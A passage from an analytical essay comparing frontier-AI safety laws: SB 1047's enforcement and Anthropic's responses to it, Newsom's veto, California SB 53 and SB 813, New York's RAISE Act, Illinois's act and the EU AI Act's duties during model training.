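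The mistake would have done little damage, because the same clause also penalised auditors who intentionally or recklessly violated any other paragraph of those provisions. That includes paragraph (7), and a knowing misrepresentation would almost always be intentional. In a similar slip, the bill required auditors to follow the agency's rules under subdivision (d) of the Government Code section, which covers computing thresholds, instead of subdivision (e), which covers audits. A court could have corrected both errors by reading the bill in light of its evident purpose.

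The clause allowed fines of up to $50,000 "for a first violation of Section 22604", up to $100,000 for any subsequent violation, and up to $10 million in total for related violations. Section 22604 covers only operators of computing clusters, so the bill, read literally, gave no figure for an auditor's first violation. A court might have applied the $50,000 limit to auditors too, as the legislature seems to have intended, or decided that it could not impose a fine whose amount the legislature had not set. Either way, the fine would have been small compared with the fees an auditor might hope to earn from a frontier developer over several years, and the auditor would have worried more about damage to its reputation.

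### What Anthropic asked for in July

Anthropic's letter of 23 July, which took a "support if amended" position, was the most detailed criticism of these enforcement provisions from a company the bill would have covered. Anthropic accepted that AI could soon enable catastrophes and that private firms had too little incentive to prevent them. It objected to what it called "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement", in which state officials would define good safety practice while the field was still working it out, and would sue companies that fell short even if no harm had occurred.

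Anthropic proposed deterrence instead of prescriptive rules. Each developer would decide what its protocol contained, but would share liability for a catastrophe if a defect in the protocol had materially contributed to it, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic answered the objection that nobody sues the maker of a terrorist's laptop by pointing out that a laptop maker has no realistic way to prevent the attack, while a developer can train a model to refuse to help.

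Anthropic would have kept enforcement before harm for cases where a company failed to develop, publish or implement a protocol or made materially false statements about one, and for imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety. Anthropic did not specify in its letter whether the state should be able to impose fines in those cases, but it clearly treated them as matters for a regulator.

### What it got in August

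In a 21 August letter to Governor Newsom, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It believed the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, but said it was not certain.

| Anthropic's request in July | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Done, but the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
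| Let the agency only raise the computing threshold | The agency could move it either way |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Done |
| Publish redacted protocols in place of filing them with the state | Done, with a copy to the Attorney General |
| Leave the contents of the protocol to the company | Not done; nine required items remained |
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Done in part: fines narrower, court orders available for everything |
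| Remove references to perjury | Done |
| Replace deletion of a model with "full securing", which keeps a few well-guarded copies | Neither remedy named |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Done |
| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | Not done |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Not done |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol, by direct employees | Mostly not done |

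The company's remaining worries concerned audits and injunctions. It feared that audits would make the agency's guidance compulsory in practice. Developers only had to consider the guidance, but the agency also wrote binding rules for auditors, who had to assess compliance with the whole section, including its references to reasonable care. If the guidance had recommended testing a model every week during training, and the agency had told auditors to report any departure from its guidance, a developer that tested every six weeks for good reasons could have faced a published finding of noncompliance.

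Anthropic thought this outcome unlikely on its reading of the bill, and that seems right. The agency's power covered the auditing process, so rules about how often to test a model would have been hard to justify under that power, and no court had to accept an auditor's opinion. An auditor's public finding against a company would still have hurt it, and a cautious company might have followed the guidance to avoid one.

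The worry about injunctions was better founded. Anthropic observed that the Attorney General could use them to enforce the entire bill before any harm, which it called "a vector for overreach", though it also thought the new arrangement substantially narrower than the old one. The worry is stronger than Anthropic presented it in its letter, because public bodies face an easier test for obtaining injunctions. But it is strongest for the definite duties, and breaches of those duties include the failures for which Anthropic itself wanted enforcement.

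For a missing protocol, the enrolled bill may even have been milder than the company's own proposal, because it ruled out a fine.

### Acting before harm, and the case for waiting

The Assembly committee's staff had relied on the argument that rules written after the first disaster come too late. Anthropic's plan partly addresses this concern, since a company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent one now. But the incentive is only as reliable as the company's own estimate of the risk. Suppose a $20 million precaution would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $50 billion disaster. The expected saving is $50 million, so a company that believes those odds will pay for the precaution. A company that thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000 expects to save only $500,000 and will not.

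Anthropic counted this freedom as an advantage. It wrote that honest sceptics could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". But if a sceptical company is wrong, the harm would fall mostly on other people, and the company may be unable to compensate them afterwards.

The counterargument is that officials can also be wrong, and their mistakes affect every company. If one company chooses a useless test, its rivals may choose better ones, and everyone learns from the comparison. A state requirement would make every company run the useless test, and the paperwork would occupy staff who might have found a better one. Anthropic added that state agencies had no experience building frontier models. Its August letter contrasted AI with aerospace and cars, where detailed rules work because the industries are mature.

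This is a good argument against the state dictating the contents of a protocol, and against fining a company whose protocol turns out to be second-rate. It is not a good argument against fining a company that has no protocol or lies about the one it has, since regulators can tell that a document is missing without a mature science of AI safety. The legislature could have kept fines before any harm for a short list of specific duties, as California did the following year in its next law on frontier models, and left disputes about reasonable care to injunctions and to lawsuits after an injury.

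In Anthropic's letter, Amodei estimated that serious misuse could become possible in as little as one to three years, and that best practices might be settled enough for prescriptive rules in as little as two to three. The gap mattered because, if both estimates were right, the dangers could arrive up to two years before anyone was ready to write detailed rules against them. During that time the state would have depended on companies having a plan and following it, but the enrolled bill let a company go without one until a court intervened.

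## What the veto and later laws kept and dropped

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's successor bill, SB 53. It has the same computing threshold and lets the state fine a company that has no safety plan, even if nobody has been hurt. New York and Illinois have since passed laws closely modelled on SB 53. No state has enacted SB 1047's duty of reasonable care or its duty to prepare for a shutdown.

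### Newsom's stated reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected first to the bill's thresholds. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", while smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings, was involved in critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

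Newsom's remaining objection was that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He pointed to the guidance the federal AI Safety Institute was writing and to his own agencies' study of threats to critical infrastructure.

Newsom rejected some of the opponents' main arguments. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted", and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He never mentioned the shutdown capability, the security duty or reasonable care, and summed up developers' obligations as "certain safeguards and policies".

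### Whether his reasons reached the duties before training

Newsom's objection to size concerned which companies the bill covered, so the legislature could have met it by lowering the thresholds without changing any duties. thezvi did not believe this objection was the real reason for the veto. Weeks earlier Newsom had worried about a "chilling effect", and a bill that covered smaller developers would have been harder to sign. thezvi attributed the veto to fear for the industry, lobbying or presidential ambition.

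His guesses about motive are hard to test, but SB 53 supports his doubts about the stated reason. Newsom signed that bill even though it kept the 10^26 threshold and added a revenue test that narrows the law further. Newsom could have answered that a crude threshold matters less when the duties are lighter. That is reasonable, but it is an objection to SB 1047's duties.

The objection about use has more serious consequences for the duties before training, because a general-purpose model has no customers or uses at that stage. A law that depended entirely on use could therefore require nothing then, though Newsom did not draw this conclusion. thezvi argued that regulating uses cannot prevent catastrophes, because people can turn a capable model to any purpose and nobody can recall published weights. He has the better argument for the harms SB 1047 covered. A model that answers billing questions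 can also help someone plan an attack, and the attacker will not register that use with the state. Newsom's approach is better suited to errors in medical or lending decisions, which the bill did not cover.

Newsom's demand for evidence is relevant to every duty, including those before training. It is a good argument against dictating tests that may soon be obsolete, but a weaker one against requiring a plan, which a company can revise as evidence comes in.

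After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that July, *SB 53* (2025), describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations through a "light-touch approach" based on transparency.

### What SB 53 requires in place of the old duties

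The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The bill drops SB 1047's $100 million cost condition. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

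Suppose a startup with $2 billion from investors and $100 million in revenue trains the example model, at a cost of $347 million. SB 1047 would have applied to the startup in full. Under SB 53, it must publish a short report on the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblower protections. The act provides no fine if the startup breaks the rules on reports and statements, because the penalty clause covers only large developers.

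A large developer has to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the successor to the safety and security protocol. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds for identifying dangerous models, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and incident response.

SB 1047's other two main preparations fared worse:

- **Security.** The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. The legislature did not require the protection to be reasonable or appropriate to the risk.
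- **Shutdown.** The final act does not mention it. In July 2025 the Assembly committee proposed that developers at least disclose whether they could shut a model down, and stressed that this would not oblige them to keep the ability. Even the disclosure is missing from the enacted text.

The act sets no deadline before training for a particular model. A large company that already has a frontier model needs a framework in place when it begins its next run, but it need not revise the framework or tell anyone about the run. For a company new to the frontier, the better reading is that the duty begins on the first day of training, because the legislature included companies that have only "initiated" training. A later date is arguable because the framework applies to the company's "frontier models", which the act defines as models "trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and the example run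 would not pass that mark until day 29 of 58.

The requirement to assess a model before internal use was also dropped. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments before or when it deploys a model, but "deploy" means making the model available to a third party. For internal use, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A company that followed its own framework could therefore use a new model to write training code for its successor before sending the state anything about the new model.

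SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, whereas SB 1047 left "mass casualties" undefined. SB 53 also expressly includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, which the enrolled SB 1047 covered less clearly.

The act defines reportable incidents much more narrowly than SB 1047 did, however. A company must report stolen weights within 15 days only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If spies copied the weights and kept them for later, the act would not require a report, whereas SB 1047 would have required one within 72 hours. A July 2025 draft of the act had included theft without injury.

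### Fines without harm, and no duty of care

The enrolled SB 1047 of 2024 imposed a duty of reasonable care and allowed fines only when a violation had caused harm or created an imminent danger. SB 53, enacted in 2025, contains no general duty of care, but it lets the Attorney General seek up to $1 million per violation without showing any harm. The violations are missing or inadequate documents, false or misleading statements, unreported incidents, and failures to comply with the company's own framework. A misleading statement made in good faith is not a violation if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

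The words "due care" appear once, in the findings, where the legislature states that collective safety "will depend in part" on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks. The findings explain the act but create no duty, so the state could not sue a company for breaching them.

Under SB 1047, the state could not have fined a company for training a model without a safety and security protocol. Under SB 53, it can seek a fine immediately if the company is a large developer, but the act does not authorize the Attorney General to seek a court order. The state might obtain one through California's unfair competition law, which allows injunctions against unlawful business practices.

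The fine is small for such a company. The maximum of $1 million equals the cost of four hours of the example run, and if the company committed five violations at once, the maximum fines would total less than the cost of a day of computing. SB 1047's ceiling for a first violation would have been $34.7 million.

The change also affects what a company should promise. Alder, the hypothetical company that ignored its excellent protocol, could be fined under SB 53 for breaking its own rules. Birch, which followed its thin protocol, would probably not be fined, provided it had addressed all ten topics truthfully. Under SB 1047, both would probably have been liable. The only pressure on Birch to promise more now comes from readers of its framework and from ordinary negligence law, which SB 53 leaves in force.

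A company can also weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. SB 1047 required companies to publish material changes but not to explain them.

### Why Anthropic supported it

In August 2024, Anthropic told Newsom that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. It endorsed SB 53 outright on 8 September 2025, while the bill was still before the legislature. Anthropic (2025) contrasted the new bill's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It said the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, and that without such a law competition could push companies to cut back their safety programmes. It would have preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for them.

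"Prescriptive technical mandates" is an odd description of the enrolled SB 1047, which let companies choose their own tests and security measures. The phrase best fits the shutdown requirement, which obliged every developer to have a particular technical ability. It also fits the June 2024 text better than the enrolled one.

The company had good reason to be pleased, because SB 53 closely follows its July 2024 requests on enforcement before harm and on the deadline for reporting incidents. The law also adds little cost for a company that already publishes such documents, while rivals that publish less have to catch up.

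The other half of Anthropic's 2024 proposal, shared liability for a catastrophe that a defective protocol helped to cause, is missing. Anthropic did call for improvements, including more detail about tests and safeguards and power for regulators to update the rules. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them. The department must also look for definitions that would let a company know before training whether the law applies.

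### New York's statement before development

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom described the act as a blueprint for other states when he signed it. New York followed it closely, but only after amending its own bill. The text its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the deployment of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text on 19 December in exchange for amendments, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, omits the ban. The legislature's findings repeat California's sentence about due care.

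Much of the rest matches SB 53 word for word, but one provision applies before training. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but not the model or its safety. One filing lasts two years unless the information or the model's ownership changes, so a company could begin several training runs under it.

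The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $58,000 over the 58-day example run, which is about the cost of 14 minutes of the run's computing. The state could perhaps also treat the missing statement as a document the company failed to transmit, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a flat cap of $1 million per violation, but the statute sets the higher cap for later violations. A company that trained in Texas with staff in San Francisco would not have to file until it deployed or operated a model in New York.

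New York also revived something close to the Frontier Model Division. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the statements, incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks, publish a list of registered developers, and recommend changes to the law. Developers will share its costs. The office can also make rules, and might use them to require developers to submit their frameworks. Its reach is still narrower than the Division's would have been, because the act does not have it review yearly certifications.

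### Illinois and compulsory audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it goes further than California and New York by requiring a yearly audit by an independent third party. The Senate-passed text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also requires large developers to make a disclosure statement before developing a frontier model in the state and to renew it every year.

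According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the statement and the whistleblower rules take effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties on 1 January 2028. During 2027, a company training only in Illinois would have to file its owners' names with the state but would not need a framework under Illinois law.

The Illinois audit revives a part of SB 1047 that California left out of SB 53, although the Assembly committee had proposed audits from 2030. The Senate's text bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. SB 1047 had left such conflicts to later rules. But the Illinois auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and transparency. Birch would pass that check, whereas an SB 1047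 auditor would have had to consider whether its plan amounted to reasonable care.

Illinois and New York both restored the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, along with SB 1047's test of when the developer has learned enough "to establish a reasonable belief". Both also adopted California's narrow definition of an incident, so the shorter deadline will apply to few events.

Levi and colleagues call the result a growing patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states have created a "de facto national compliance standard". Both descriptions are fair, because the definitions are nearly identical and a national company can keep one framework that meets the strictest version of each rule: New York's requirement that the framework be written "in detail", the 72-hour reports, and the Illinois audit.

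### Whether SB 813 rewards outside verification

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, is the only later California law that bears directly on negligence suits. Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. McNerney's office describes the scheme as voluntary, and the act specifies that no developer has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate a model.

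An earlier version of the bill was much more favorable to developers. According to LegiPlex, a legislation tracker, it would have given developers of certified models a legal presumption of reasonable care. In effect, a court would have started by assuming the company had been careful. The family in the power grid case already had to prove carelessness, so the presumption would have mattered most if it led a court to treat the certificate as a rebuttal to the family's experts.

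The enacted version does not mention reasonable care. It provides that, in a suit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a jury can consider a company's audit and still find it inadequate. SB 1047 had used nearly the same words about the quality of a developer's protocol.

The clause probably changes little, because courts already hear evidence that a company followed or ignored recognised safety practices. It also covers only audits that took place. A plaintiff arguing that a careful company would have hired a verifier would have to rely on general negligence law. The act separately prevents liability based solely on failure to comply with one of its standards. But the clause applies to any AI system and any harm, whereas SB 1047's list of considerations covered only critical harms.

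A verifier's ordinary work is also a poor substitute for checks before training. The agency's criteria concern a verifier's ability to assess a system "in operation", so a company could satisfy a verifier without showing anyone how it is preparing for its next training run.

### What the EU requires while a model is still in training

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating the training period itself. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets that condition or the provider learns that it will.

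The second trigger matters for large runs. The company in the example plans 2 × 10^26 operations, so it knows in advance that the model will pass 10^25, and its two weeks to notify could expire before training begins. Even a company that waited until the model passed 10^25, on the third day, would have to notify by about day 17.

Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks (including those from its development), report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. A company that published a weak plan and followed it perfectly could still break these duties, so they are closer to SB 1047's reasonable care than anything in the American laws. The Act does not require a shutdown capability before training.

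A company that signs the EU's voluntary code of practice agrees to have a safety framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission. If the example company notified the Commission on the first day of training, it could finish its framework when the run was nearly half complete, whereas SB 1047 would have required the protocol before training began.

The Act applies to providers that place a model on the EU market, so its duties during training assume the model will later be released there. A company that kept its model in-house in California would have a strong argument that those duties never applied. The Commission can fine covered providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set that power to begin on 2 August 2026.

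### The five laws compared

| Law | Is anything due before training? | Duty of care, or a plan to publish and follow? | Who receives the documents? | Can the state fine without harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, from 2026 | Nothing for a particular model; an existing large developer must already have a framework | A plan; "due care" only in the findings | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal-use summaries | Yes, up to $1 million per violation |
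| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | A statement of ownership and contacts, if the company develops in New York | A plan; "due care" only in the findings | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes, up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing statement |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 and 2028 | A similar statement, if the company develops in Illinois | A plan, with a yearly outside audit | The public; the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General | Yes, on the same scale as New York |
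| California SB 813, from 2027 | No | Neither; outside verification is optional | The agency and legislature receive reports from verifiers; developers file nothing | No fines |
| EU AI Act | A notice within two weeks of knowing the model will pass 10^25 operations, which can fall before training | Duties to assess and mitigate risk and to secure the model | The European Commission | Yes, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

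### Federal attempts to override the states

A federal law could displace any of the American laws in the table. California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts (overrides) it. California and New York would also let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule that the state had recognised. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole act, but only if those rules included comparably strict independent audits.

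Congress has considered blocking state AI laws without setting comparable federal rules. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip from a budget bill a measure intended to keep states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his advisers to draft legislation that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so its effect depends on the administration winning those cases or persuading Congress to pass the legislation.

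States kept legislating after the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois and California passed their laws in 2026. When Newsom signed SB 813 in September, McNerney still described Washington as "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks. A developer planning a training run in late 2026 therefore has to prepare for the state laws, although a federal statute could replace them before the Illinois audits begin.
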